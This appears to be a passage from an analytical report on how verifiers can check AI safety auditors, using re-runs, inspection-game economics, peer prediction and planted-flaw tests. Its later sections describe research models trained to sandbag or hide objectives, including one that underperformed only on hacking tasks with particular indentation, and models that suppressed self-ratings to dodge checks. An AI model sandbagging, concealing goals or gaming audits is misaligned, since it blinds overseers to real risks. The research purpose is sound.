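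The number of tasks and the cut-off both change these results.

| Tasks repeated | Successes needed to flag | Detection probability | False-alarm probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 6 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| 200 | 16 | 0.999 | 0.04 |
| 200 | 24 | 0.90 | under 0.001 |

With 20 tasks, the verifier misses at least four in ten false reports unless it accepts more false alarms. With 200 tasks, it can catch nearly every false report at the same false-alarm rate, or catch nine in ten and almost never accuse an honest auditor. These probabilities also help determine how often a verifier must re-check auditors to deter false reports.

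The false-alarm figures are somewhat too low because they treat the auditor's 5% as the true rate. An honest auditor's result can differ from the true rate by chance. If the true rate is 8% and the auditor runs 100 tasks, it will see five or fewer successes about 18% of the time. A verifier who then repeats 50 tasks will flag an honest report of 5% about 21% of the time, five times the rate in the table. The verifier could allow for chance in both results, but would then miss more false reports. A change in the hosted model is a separate problem because it could shift all 50 results at once. It therefore seems safer to treat a flag as a reason to ask for the auditor's records than as proof of fraud.

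### What the same method misses

A verifier who copies the auditor's method also copies its weaknesses. Take AISI's example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the auditor and verifier both use the lower limit, each should get about 5%, and the 50-task check will raise a flag only 4% of the time. If the verifier used the higher limit instead, the check would almost certainly raise one. But that flag would not show that the auditor had skipped work, because an honest auditor using the lower limit would also have reported 5%.

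The verifier therefore needs to re-run the evaluation twice, once with the auditor's stated method to test whether the reported figure is believable, and once with the verifier's own best elicitation to test whether the reassuring conclusion holds. The two results can differ widely even when everyone is competent. Stein-Perlman reports that Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from one of its own models on a set of AI research tasks, while METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same model, though Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable.

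Neither re-run will catch an auditor who guesses well. If the auditor writes down 5% without running anything and the true figure is 5%, the report will pass the 50-task check 96% of the time. Guessing well may not be hard when a new model resembles the last one. SecureBio found no distinct step up in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities, so someone who just adjusted the previous results slightly might have come close on many of the tests, though not on DNA screening.

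## How often auditors must be re-checked, and what it costs

A verifier that repeats 50 tasks can expose a large enough false report about 78% of the time. Re-checking every audit this way would be expensive and may be unnecessary, because an auditor with enough to lose will do the work even if most audits are not re-checked. The share of audits that must be re-checked depends on how much the auditor saves by skipping the work and how much it loses if the verifier faults it.

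### When honest work pays

Suppose a developer pays an auditor a fixed fee. Doing the evaluation costs the auditor c more than inventing a result. An invented result also brings a gain b from pleasing the client, such as a better chance of next year's contract. The verifier re-checks a randomly chosen share p of all audits. A re-check catches an invented result with probability d and wrongly faults an honest one with probability f. An auditor that the verifier faults, rightly or wrongly, loses L, which covers fines, lost clients and any ban.

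The fee is the same either way, so it drops out of the comparison. An honest auditor spends c and expects to lose p × f × L through false alarms. An auditor that skips the work gains b and expects to lose p × d × L. Honest work pays at least as well if

p(d − f)L ≥ c + b.

As an illustration, let c be $0.4 million, b $0.2 million and L $3 million. The 50-task re-run gives d = 0.78 and f = 0.04. If the verifier re-checked every audit, an auditor that skipped the work would expect to lose 0.74 × $3 million, or $2.22 million, more than an honest one. Skipping gains it only $0.6 million, so the verifier needs to re-check only about 27% of audits (0.6 ÷ 2.22) to remove the incentive to skip.

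If each re-check costs $100,000 (also an invented figure), the verifier spends about $27,000 per audit, which is small compared with the $400,000 of work it protects. Honest auditors also face a 27% chance of a re-check and, if re-checked, a 4% chance of a false alarm that costs them $3 million. Their expected loss is about $32,000 per audit, which they would have to add to their fees. The verifier could reduce this loss by asking for an auditor's records before finding fault.

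### A fine that is too small

The result depends heavily on L. Scholl put the fine for FTX's accountants at $745,000, and the SEC (2024) confirms that the firm, Prager Metis, agreed to a civil penalty of that amount over two audit reports. If L is $745,000 and the other figures stay the same, an auditor that skips the work expects to lose at most 0.74 × $745,000, or about $551,000, more than an honest one. Skipping gains it $600,000, so it comes out about $49,000 ahead even if the verifier re-checks every audit. L would have to be at least $811,000 for any re-check rate to deter skipping.

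Besides paying the fine, Prager Metis agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its audit policies and to accept limits on taking new audit clients. Those limits may have cost it more than the fine, but the SEC put no figure on them. The case was also about negligence, since the SEC alleged that the firm had failed to follow auditing standards and had not properly assessed whether it was competent to audit FTX. The calculation therefore applies to an auditor that expects to lose about $745,000 in total, and does not show that Prager Metis profited from bad work.

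A larger re-run can partly make up for a small penalty. The table uses the detection and false-alarm probabilities calculated earlier for re-runs of different sizes, and keeps c + b at $0.6 million.

| Tasks repeated | Successes needed to flag | Re-check rate needed if L is $3 million | Honest audits wrongly faulted at that rate | Re-check rate needed if L is $745,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 38% | 3.1% | None is enough |
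| 20 | 4 | 61% | 1.2% | None is enough |
| 50 | 6 | 27% | 1.1% | None is enough |
| 200 | 16 | 21% | 0.8% | 84% |
| 200 | 24 | 22% | under 0.1% | 89% |

With the larger penalty, re-running 200 tasks in each re-check instead of 50 lowers the required re-check rate only from 27% to about 21%, so the verifier repeats three times as many tasks overall. The main benefit is fewer false alarms. With the smaller penalty, re-running 200 tasks makes deterrence possible, but the verifier has to re-check nearly every audit.

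All these rates assume that the invented report is clearly wrong. If an auditor guesses the true figure, d equals f and the left side of the condition is zero, so re-running tasks cannot deter that auditor, however often it is done and however large the penalty. The verifier therefore also has to ask for transcripts.

### If the verifier decides afterwards

The 27% rate works only if auditors believe the verifier will keep to it. Suppose the verifier makes no promise and decides whether to re-check after each report arrives. A re-check still costs $0.1 million, and exposing an unperformed audit is worth $5 million to the verifier because of the harm it prevents. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

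If every auditor did the work, each re-check would waste $0.1 million, so the verifier would stop re-checking. Auditors would then start skipping the work, which would make re-checks worthwhile again. So in equilibrium, some auditors skip the work and the verifier re-checks some audits, at rates that give neither side a reason to change.

Let q be the share of audits that go unperformed. The verifier is indifferent when the expected value of a re-check equals its cost:

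q × 0.78 × $5 million = $0.1 million.

This gives a q of about 2.6%, so one audit in 39 is still empty. Auditors are indifferent at the same re-check rate as in the first example, about 27%, so the verifier pays for the same number of re-checks.

Doubling the penalty to $6 million would leave the share of unperformed audits at 2.6%, because that share depends only on the verifier's costs and benefits. Auditors would then need only a 13.5% chance of a re-check to be indifferent between performing an audit and skipping it, so the verifier would check half as often. As a result, unperformed audits that the verifier never exposes would rise from about 2.0% of all audits to 2.3%.

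Cheaper re-checks reduce the share of audits that go unperformed, to 1.3% if each re-check costs $50,000. The share depends just as much on how highly the verifier values catching a skipped audit, and a verifier may care less about the harm than the public does. If it values a catch at $500,000, about a quarter of audits go unperformed. If it values a catch at less than about $128,000, a re-check is never worth its cost, so the verifier does none and every auditor in the model skips the work.

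### Binding the verifier in advance

A verifier can avoid this outcome by committing to a published rate. If it promises to re-check 28% of audits and does so, every auditor in the example is better off doing the audit than skipping it. The verifier spends almost the same as in the inspection game, but no auditor skips the work. A higher penalty also becomes useful, because doubling it lets the verifier halve the published rate without encouraging anyone to cheat.

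The promised re-check rate is hard to maintain. Once the promise deters cheating, the re-checks find only false alarms, and whoever controls the verifier's budget will see $28,000 per audit spent for no apparent benefit. The commitment is weak if the verifier can quietly lower the rate. A law could fix the rate, or auditors could pay for the re-checks in advance through a levy that the verifier may not spend on anything else.

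Discretion also has an advantage, since an experienced reviewer may notice that a report looks wrong and examine it more closely. *Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) models this trade-off, using the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 as its example. Before the Act, American accounting firms reviewed one another's work. Afterwards, a public board, the PCAOB, inspected the auditors of listed companies under procedures set in advance.

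In the model, a firm wants to invest in a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm always claims the project is good. The auditor chooses its level of effort, defined as the probability that it recognises a bad project. A stakeholder representing investors then decides how thoroughly to check clean opinions. It never checks unfavourable opinions, because in this model they are always right. If a check reveals that a project with a clean opinion is bad, the investment stops and the auditor pays a penalty. Each further increase in effort or in the thoroughness of checks costs more than the last.

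Gao and colleagues compare two extreme arrangements. Under "judgment", the stakeholder gets a private clue about the project and decides afterwards how hard to check. Under "commitment", it gets no clue but fixes the level of checking before the auditor starts work. They prove that the stakeholder prefers judgment only if the clue is informative enough.

Their equations show how large the difference can be. The table uses invented values for the investment at stake, which is 0.8 times the parameter that sets the cost of checking, and for the penalty, which is 0.8 times the parameter that sets the cost of effort.

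| Arrangement | Auditor's effort | Chance that a check exposes a bad project | Bad project goes ahead unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment with a useless clue | 0.15 | 0.37 | 27% |
| Commitment | 0.19 | 0.48 | 21% |
| Judgment with a perfect clue | 0.32 | 0.80 | 7% |

With no auditor and no checks, the last figure would be 50%. Commitment improves on uninformed judgment because the stakeholder takes into account that more checking makes the auditor work harder. But a reviewer who could always identify bad projects would do far better than either.

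Under judgment, a higher penalty reduces checking, but the auditor still works harder. If the penalty in the example rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and the clue is useless, the chance that a check exposes a bad project falls from 0.368 to 0.364, while effort rises from 0.147 to 0.164. The auditor can adjust its effort gradually, and the stakeholder checks less only because it expects better work. In the inspection game, the auditor can only do the audit or skip it, and the share that skips has to stay at the level where the verifier is indifferent between checking and not checking. Real auditors can adjust their effort or skip the audit entirely, so a higher penalty may reduce careless work more than it reduces outright fakes.

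Gao and colleagues also find that expensive checks favour commitment, and AI evaluations are costly to repeat. Reviewers' clues are probably weak as well, because an invented low score can look just like a real one. Both points favour a published rate. The argument is only theoretical, though. In Gao and colleagues' model, the auditor is penalised only when the project turns out to be bad, so an auditor that skips the work on a good project is always safe. In an AI evaluation, however, a verifier that inspects transcripts can fault the auditor for skipping the work even when the AI model is harmless.

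A verifier could also combine the two arrangements, choosing most re-checks by lottery and keeping some for reports that look suspicious, such as one whose scores match the developer's exactly.

### Should good news get more checks?

So far the re-check rate has been the same for every report. Economists have asked whether it should depend on what the report claims since at least 1979, when Robert Townsend published a model of what he called costly state verification. In the model, a lender can't see how much a borrower earned and has to pay to find out. If the lender must either always or never check a given kind of report, the best contract looks like an ordinary loan, in which the lender inspects the books only when a borrower claims to be unable to repay in full.

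In 1989 Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed that random checks can do better than checking every borrower who reports a bad year. Suppose a borrower owes $60,000 after a good year and $20,000 after a bad one, so lying about a good year saves $40,000. If a check exposes the lie, the borrower pays the missing $40,000 plus a $40,000 penalty. With a 50% chance of being checked, a liar's expected extra payment is $40,000, the same amount the lie saves. The lender can therefore deter lying by inspecting only slightly more than half of the borrowers who report a bad year.

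The lender doesn't need to check reports of a good year because nobody gains by falsely reporting one. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, apply similar reasoning to claims for public benefits, where an office publishes a separate checking rate for each kind of claim. In one of their examples, a low claim pays 1, a high claim pays 2, and the penalty for a false high claim is 4. Someone entitled to 1 can gain 1 by lying, so a 25% chance of a check on high claims is enough to remove the expected gain, and low claims need no checks.

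At exactly 25%, such a person is indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Das and colleagues assume that people then do whatever is worst for the office, so the rate must be slightly higher. The same applies to the 27% in the first example. They also find that higher penalties and cheaper checks never hurt an office that has committed to its rates, unlike in the inspection game. But they assume that every check exposes a lie and that the penalty is at least as large as the payment. A 50-task re-run misses about 22% of false reports, so an auditor that gains $600,000 by skipping the work can still profit despite risking a larger penalty of $745,000.

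Under their assumptions, the office also gains nothing by adjusting its rates after seeing how many people make each claim. One assumption is that no single person can noticeably change the overall pattern of claims. That is reasonable for millions of benefit claims but not for AI auditing, where only a handful of organisations can test the strongest models and a single one could noticeably change the pattern.

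In AI auditing, clients usually prefer reassuring reports, so this theory implies that those reports should be checked more often. An auditor has little reason to invent an alarming result that will delay its client's launch. If an alarming report brings no gain, b is zero or negative, and a lower checking rate is enough to deter skipping. Some checking is still necessary because the auditor saves c by skipping. In the first example, the required rate is 18% when b is zero.

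In practice, developers may check alarming findings more than reassuring ones. A developer has a strong reason to reproduce a fault that could delay a release, and much less reason to repeat a test that found nothing. SecureBio's finding about DNA screening, for example, led OpenAI to change the model. If alarming findings do get more scrutiny, an auditor can avoid it by leaving them out.

### Checks that depend on the report

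*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this incentive in a different setting. The researchers asked language models to answer questions and then rate, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the question had influenced the answer. In a hiring question, the parts might be a candidate's identity, punctuality and experience. To check a rating, the researchers changed that part of the question three times and measured how often the model's answer changed. The model lost points according to the squared difference between its rating and that frequency.

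If the chance of a check doesn't depend on the ratings, the model scores best by rating truthfully. Zhang and colleagues then made the chance of a check proportional to the rating, which concentrates effort on the parts the model rates as most influential. But three trials give a noisy measurement, so even a truthful rating loses some points when it is checked. A part rated 0 is never checked and loses none. The model can therefore raise its score by rating every part 0, even if some parts did influence it.

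They tested the idea on three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models, using 200 problems from each of four datasets: BBQ (social bias), GSM8K (school mathematics), HotpotQA (questions that draw on several paragraphs) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need common sense). They then used the models' answers to calculate what a perfectly self-interested agent would report.

With proportional checks, this simulated agent rated 36.9% of the parts at zero to avoid scrutiny. With checks that ignored the ratings, it reported truthfully every time. Spreading 10% of the checks equally across all parts and allocating the rest in proportion to the ratings brought truthful reporting back to about 98%, with no increase in the total number of checks. Giving the agent a bonus for each rated part that the verifier checked worked poorly, because the agent then claimed that irrelevant parts had influenced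 it.

The real models behaved less consistently than the simulated agent. When Zhang and colleagues gave them a list of possible reports with the expected reward for each, the models nearly always suppressed their ratings under proportional checks and told the truth under checks that ignored the ratings. When they had to work out the rewards from a description of the rules, they adapted much less. An audit firm that bids for contracts every year would probably work out the rules, so it may behave more like the simulated agent than the real models.

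Noisier checks need a minimum above 10%. Suppose a question has two parts, changing either one alters the answer half the time, and the verifier makes one check with three trials. A truthful report loses 0.083 points on average from noise. A report of two zeros loses 0.333 points if the verifier checks it, but only the reserved share of checks can fall on such a report. A truthful report therefore loses less on average than a report of zeros only if that share is above 0.083 ÷ 0.333, or 25%. AI evaluations can be very noisy, so a verifier should not assume that 10% will be enough.

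If only reassuring reports were re-checked, an honest auditor that found a model harmless would face more false alarms than one that reported a mild concern, and might add a mild concern to avoid them. It seems best to re-check every kind of report often enough to deter auditors from skipping work, and to re-check reassuring reports even more often.

### Where the calculation breaks down

An auditor can't lose more than it has, so a small firm with $500,000 in assets and no valuable future business has an L of at most $500,000, whatever the legal penalty. That is below the $811,000 needed in the first example, so no re-check rate would deter it. The threat of a ban adds little if the owner plans to close the firm anyway. A verifier could require each auditor to deposit a bond or carry insurance, but this would be hard on small nonprofits, which make up much of the field.

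Because so few auditors can test the strongest models, regulators may also hesitate to impose the full penalty. If auditors expect only one in three findings of fault to lead to the $3 million loss, their expected loss per finding is $1 million, and the required re-check rate rises from 27% to 81%.

The verifier also has to choose at random what to examine within each audit. If auditors know that it always repeats the biology questions and never reads the transcripts of hacking tests, they can do the biology properly and neglect the rest, and a 27% checking rate for biology won't deter them. The verifier should make this selection after the auditor has submitted its full results, and every part of the work should have some chance of being selected, including the parts that are slow to check.

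The verifier can also skip its work, saving $0.1 million each time it approves an audit without checking it. This is harder to notice when cheating is rare, because a verifier that has deterred all cheating and one that does nothing both report that they caught nobody. Genuine re-runs, however, should produce some false alarms. With a 4% false-alarm probability, a verifier that re-ran 100 honest audits would have only about a 1.7% chance of raising no flags, so a perfectly clean record would be suspicious. But a verifier that knew this could invent a few flags and then withdraw them. Its supervisor could include some known-answer tests among the verifier's cases or have another organisation repeat a sample of its re-checks. Either would cost money, and someone would have to want to know whether the verifier was doing its work.

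### A lottery for safety research

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes random re-checks of published AI safety research. Such checks seem to be rare. In a pilot study of ten papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie coded the papers alone and the sample is very small, but the upper end of the confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check is only 27.8%.

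The proposal sorts claims by how much depends on them, with lighter duties for exploratory ideas and ordinary research results. Claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures, and claims used to justify releasing a model or making policy, would enter a lottery. The lottery would send a fixed fraction of them to a third party, which would try to reproduce or break the result. Random selection would prevent journals and conferences from choosing convenient cases. Separately, conferences and funders would check randomly chosen accepted papers and funded projects to confirm that the promised data and code exist and match the description.

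Authors would also have to publish a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each of their files. A file changed afterwards would no longer match its hash, so authors could not quietly repair their work after the draw. This matters for audits too, because an auditor that could fill in missing transcripts after learning of a re-check would lower the detection probability.

Navaie gives neither the fraction of claims the lottery would select nor the penalty, so nobody can yet work out whether it would deter an empty claim. Under the proposal, organisers can raise the fraction for the claims with the highest stakes. A researcher might lose only a publication and some reputation, and a company that needs the claim to launch a product might accept that risk.

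The sorting could also let a laboratory avoid full verification by presenting its strongest claims as less important ones. Navaie argues that the lottery prevents this, but the lottery draws only from the higher categories. The problem resembles the suppression that Zhang and colleagues found, and the remedy would be similar. Either every claim would need some chance of full verification, or someone other than the author would have to assign its category. The random checks on data and code cover part of the gap, but they don't test whether the result is true.

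Navaie acknowledges that a well-funded organisation could still produce convincing but empty records, and that a laboratory adopting the rules alone would bear costs that its competitors avoid. One suggested solution is for conferences to require the checks from everyone who submits a safety claim. But developers need conference approval much less than academics do, and many of their safety claims appear in system cards that no conference reviews.

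## Testing auditors with known answers and against each other

Besides re-running part of an audit, a verifier can judge an auditor in two other ways. It can give the auditor a known-answer test, which is a case whose correct result the verifier already knows, or it can compare the auditor's report with other auditors' reports on the same model. Agreement between auditors is poor evidence that any of them did the work, though comparing reports seems to take less effort because nobody has to establish the correct result.

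### Why agreement misleads

Suppose two auditors label a series of models, calling each one "safe" or "unsafe". If both are lazy and always say "safe", they agree every time. Two diligent auditors who are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), which is 82% of the time. A verifier that paid auditors for agreeing would therefore pay the lazy pair more.

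Pairing a lazy auditor with a diligent one may not expose it either. If 90% of the models really are safe, the diligent auditor calls 82% of them safe, counting its mistakes. The lazy auditor, which calls every model safe, therefore agrees with it 82% of the time, as often as a second diligent auditor would. If 95% of the models are safe, the lazy auditor agrees 86% of the time, more often than a second diligent auditor would.

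Counting correct verdicts has the same weakness. If 90% of models are safe, an auditor who always says "safe" is right 90% of the time, as often as a diligent auditor who correctly judges 90% of safe models and 90% of unsafe ones. A verifier that sets known-answer tests can fix this by choosing how many of the test models are unsafe. If half are, the lazy auditor's accuracy falls to 50% while the diligent auditor's stays at 90%.

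### Paying for more agreement than chance

Peer prediction pays evaluators according to how their reports relate to one another, so nobody needs to know the truth. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, designed a version for online workers who choose how much effort to put in. Schemes of this type score two evaluators by how often they agree on the same case, minus how often one's report on one case matches the other's report on a different case. Two auditors who always say "safe" match just as often on different models as on the same one, so they score zero.

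The table applies this formula to the auditors above when 90% of models are safe. The last row shows a pair that has found a shortcut.

| Pair of auditors | Agreement on the same model | Match across different models | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always say "safe" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| One diligent, one always says "safe" | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Both diligent | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Both use a shared shortcut that flags half the models | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

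*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extends the method to reports with more than two possible answers. It proves that, in its model, no other equilibrium pays more than honest reporting, and any strategy that avoids the effort pays strictly less.

The reward for diligence is small and uncertain, though. Covering the $400,000 of work in the earlier example would take about $3.5 million per point of score. Each diligent auditor would then gain about $1 million when the two agreed on a model and lose about $2.4 million when they disagreed. Comparing hundreds of answers instead of one verdict would reduce the role of luck.

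### A shortcut that everyone can see

The last row of the table is a bigger problem. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) points out that proofs like the one above assume each evaluator has only one source of information about each case. In the paper's main example, students grade one another's essays. A student can read an essay carefully, which takes effort, or glance at its length and formatting, which takes almost none. Students who only glance all see the same thing, so their grades agree perfectly. Because those grades still vary from essay to essay, the students keep a high score even after chance agreement is subtracted.

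For auditors, the shortcut could be the developer's system card or even the model's name. Suppose two auditors flag every model whose name begins with a letter from A to M, which covers half the models. They earn more than four times the diligent pair's score. If only one switched to honest work, it would gain nothing because their reports would match less often. Economists call this stable outcome an uninformative equilibrium because the reports provide no information about the models.

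Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that if a scheme relies only on evaluators' reports and has to work without advance knowledge of how their information is related, there is some setting in which all the evaluators would do better by using a shortcut. They cite several experiments in which people reported honestly and one in which people coordinated on uninformative answers.

They then let the operator compare a random share of reports with those of a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant. The trusted reports can contain random errors but must be right on average. For the unchecked cases, the operator can pay by peer prediction or pay a flat amount. They prove that, under certain conditions, flat payment never needs more checks than any of the peer-prediction schemes they studied, even though peer prediction uses extra information.

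An invented example shows why. Half the cases contain a fault, and careful work costs an evaluator $1 per case. On a checked case, the evaluator earns $10 if its report matches the trusted one and loses $10 if it matches a trusted report on an unrelated case. If the evaluator and the trusted checker are each right 90% of the time, careful work earns $10 × (0.82 − 0.50), or $3.20 on average. The shortcut has nothing to do with the faults, so it earns nothing. With flat payment for unchecked cases, careful work pays if

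p × $3.20 ≥ $1,

where p is the share of cases checked. Checking about 31% of cases is enough, whatever the other evaluators do.

Now suppose the operator pays for unchecked cases by the same formula, using another evaluator's report in place of the trusted one. If everyone works carefully, each earns $3.20 per case and keeps $2.20 after the cost of effort. If everyone uses the shortcut, each earns $5 on every unchecked case and nothing on checked ones. Careful work leaves the group better off only if

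$2.20 ≥ (1 − p) × $5,

so the operator has to check at least 56% of cases. Getting one evaluator to abandon the shortcut while the rest keep using it would take about 73%. The peer payments reward the shortcut, and the operator needs the extra checks to cancel that reward.

The theorem applies only if evaluators share a shortcut that, without checks, would earn a higher reward than honest work even if honest work took no effort. It also assumes that the reward for a checked case is fixed, and it ignores the total reward the operator gives out. Within those limits, the simple design seems practical. Two of the three authors had already helped run a peer-grading system of this kind, and a three-year study of a large class found that it worked well.

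### Why a later study favoured peer prediction

*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reaches a more favourable conclusion. It rates each peer-prediction scheme by the share of tasks a spot-checker would have to check to motivate workers equally well. In the main simulation, 50 workers each handled 50 of 500 tasks, and five workers answered each task. Workers could choose any effort level from 0 to 1, and the scheme ranked them by score and paid them for each rival they beat.

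For sustaining an effort level of 0.6, paying workers for plain agreement worked better than checking 60% of the tasks, and the scheme from Shnayder and colleagues worked slightly less well than checking 50%. Peer prediction worked much less well when everyone made little effort, because each worker was scored against answers that were mostly noise.

Two of the three reasons Xu and colleagues give for the difference from the earlier result concern payment. They pay workers by rank, whereas Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown add up a separate payment for each case. They also adjust the size of the payments to suit each scheme, whereas the earlier model fixes them. In the example above, under flat payment, doubling the rewards for checked cases would halve the share of cases that need checking.

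The remaining reason, which matters most for auditors, is that the two studies model lack of effort differently. In the 2016 model, evaluators who make no effort all see the same shortcut and agree perfectly, whereas in the 2024 simulation they answer at random and agree only by chance. Xu and colleagues also assume that workers report what they observe, which rules out a pact to give the same answer every time. These assumptions help explain how rewarding plain agreement could do so well, even though it would give full pay to two auditors who always say "safe". Xu and colleagues acknowledge that signals requiring little effort could still support "a very strong critique" of peer prediction.

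The 2016 model probably fits AI auditors better, because they can all read the system card, look up the previous AI model's scores and guess what the client hopes to hear. There are also too few of them for a tournament like the simulated one. Comparing their reports may still be useful once known-answer tests or re-checks have led most auditors to do the work, since Xu and colleagues found peer prediction most effective in that situation.

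### Slipping in a flawed model

To set a known-answer test, a verifier needs a model with a known flaw. Researchers make such models, called model organisms, by deliberately training a flaw into an ordinary model. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to please the automated scorers used in AI training and to hide that aim. They then gave the model to four teams. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the aim. These teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret.

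That exercise included no harmless models, so it could not reveal whether a team simply suspected everything. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included some in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, which involved researchers from AISI, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic. A "red team" of three or four people prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, or hiding their true ability on some tests. The other three were harmless, but the red team had made them look suspicious. One used too many double negatives, one switched languages in the middle of its reasoning, and one was a small model padded to look larger.

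A "blue team" of similar size had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how the red team had made the models. It had more access than most outside auditors get, including the models' full internals and a weaker model it knew to be harmless. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours but could not train the models, and it classified only one of the five correctly. It was more than 90% confident that each of the harmless models was sandbagging, and it concluded that Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers, was "the only model that should be deployed".

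In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer raised its scores sharply and exposed it as a sandbagger. But the team dropped its correct suspicion of the other sandbagger, Oak. Oak underperformed only on hacking tasks, and only when the tool descriptions used the usual four-space indentation. The team's final verdicts were correct for two of the five models.

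An auditor who did no work and called all five models safe would have been right about three. A verifier grading only the verdicts would therefore have ranked that auditor above a team that worked 240 person-hours. The exercise was harsher than a test of auditors needs to be, because the red team chose both the flaws and the tests to mislead. In an easier trial round with a 40-hour limit, ordinary prompting and reading transcripts mostly worked, although the blue team missed one sandbagger.

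### Choosing a flaw that only real work would find

A verifier that wants to know whether an auditor did the work should choose a flaw that the promised tests are certain to reveal. In the earlier invented example, the auditor agreed to ask 300 biology questions but asks only 30. Suppose the verifier trains a model to include the same odd sentence in its answers to 20 of those 300 questions. An auditor who asks all 300 and reads the answers will notice the sentence. But an auditor who asks a random 30 has about an 89% chance of seeing it at least once, and could report the flaw after doing a tenth of the work.

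A flaw that affects fewer questions is better at exposing partial work. The auditor who asks 30 questions has a 59% chance of missing a flaw that affects five and a 90% chance of missing one that affects only one. The flaw must appear every time an affected question is asked, or the verifier will also fault auditors who asked every question.

A separate test of this kind is expensive. Based on the earlier figures, the auditor would have to do $400,000 of work on a model that nobody plans to release. That is four times the cost of a re-check, and it doesn't include the cost of training the flaw into the model.

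Adding a flawed variant to a real audit would take much less work, because nobody would have to train a special model. OpenAI, for example, could supply the GPT-6.2 Astra variant without biological safeguards under a neutral label, and any auditor who ran the DNA-screening test would notice that the variant never refused. But a developer that wanted a lenient auditor could tell the auditor which variant was the test, so the verifier should control the labels and the delivery.

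### What gives a planted flaw away

An auditor who recognises the test model can work hard on it and skip the others. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how easy it can be to recognise a model altered by extra training, given access to its internals and those of the original. They compared the two models' internal activity on the first few words of random web text. The differences often revealed the subject of the extra training, even though the text was unrelated to it. An AI agent with this information identified the broad purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

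Mixing unrelated material into the training data removed most of these traces but sometimes also weakened the flaw. An auditor who can only send prompts could not make this comparison, so a planted flaw is easier to hide from auditors with less access.

Even those auditors might notice that a doctored model talks oddly. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 published models with planted decision rules. On average, the models scored only about 86% as high as the originals on chat quality, and their written reasoning was often easy to tell from the originals'. Retraining them with a method that contrasts preferred and rejected answers restored much of what they had lost. Wang and colleagues also suggest averaging the flawed model's internal settings with the original's, which makes the model more natural but somewhat weakens the flaw.

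Ordinary business details could also reveal the test. An auditor may wonder why a model has no launch date or why the developer's staff know so little about it.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

An auditor who finds a planted flaw might not find a natural one. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The training method still strongly affected how easily tools for reading a model's internals could find the quirk. Quirks built into a model's normal training were often harder to find than those added afterwards.

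Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar effect with an AI agent as the investigator. The agent's average success rate was 51% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their flaws from documents describing those flaws. The rate was 22% on the hardest group, which had learned from sample conversations and then received stronger training not to confess. Both groups had the same 14 types of flaw, so an auditor's result could depend on how the verifier planted the flaw.

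Natural flaws could be harder or easier to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planting a flaw through narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, while a natural flaw may be more spread out. But Taylor and colleagues note that a model that sandbags without being trained to might show signs of this in its written reasoning, whereas their models were trained directly to underperform. Known-answer tests are therefore better evidence of whether an auditor looked for flaws than of how well it would find them in the next real model.

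A single miss is weak evidence that an auditor wasn't diligent. If a diligent auditor misses 30% of planted flaws, it has a 2.7% chance of missing three in a row, assuming the misses are independent. It seems fairer to impose a large penalty only after several misses.

### A second auditor or a random re-check

A relying party could also ask for full audits of every model by two different firms. Based on the earlier figures, the second audit would add at least $400,000 per model, about 15 times the $27,000 per model that random re-checks cost.

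Paying for a second audit can catch unsafe models that the first one misses. If each diligent auditor misses 10% of unsafe models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1% of unsafe models, but at least one will wrongly flag 19% of safe ones. The 1% is probably too low, because firms that use the same methods tend to miss the same things.

Comparing the two verdicts does little to deter an auditor from skipping the work. When 90% of models are safe, a lazy auditor who always says "safe" disagrees with a diligent partner 18% of the time, the same rate as a second diligent auditor would. A penalty for disagreeing therefore gives auditors no reason to do the work. The verifier would have to compare the two audits question by question, or investigate each dispute and punish missed dangers more heavily than false alarms. Heavier punishment for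 missed dangers would discourage laziness because the lazy auditor misses every unsafe model, while a diligent one misses only a tenth of them.

Two auditors can also collude easily. Each saves $400,000 if both write "safe", and they may not need to discuss it because both know what the client wants. The risk is greater if the developer chooses both firms. Not telling either auditor whether there is a second one would help, but each could still easily guess that another auditor would write "safe".

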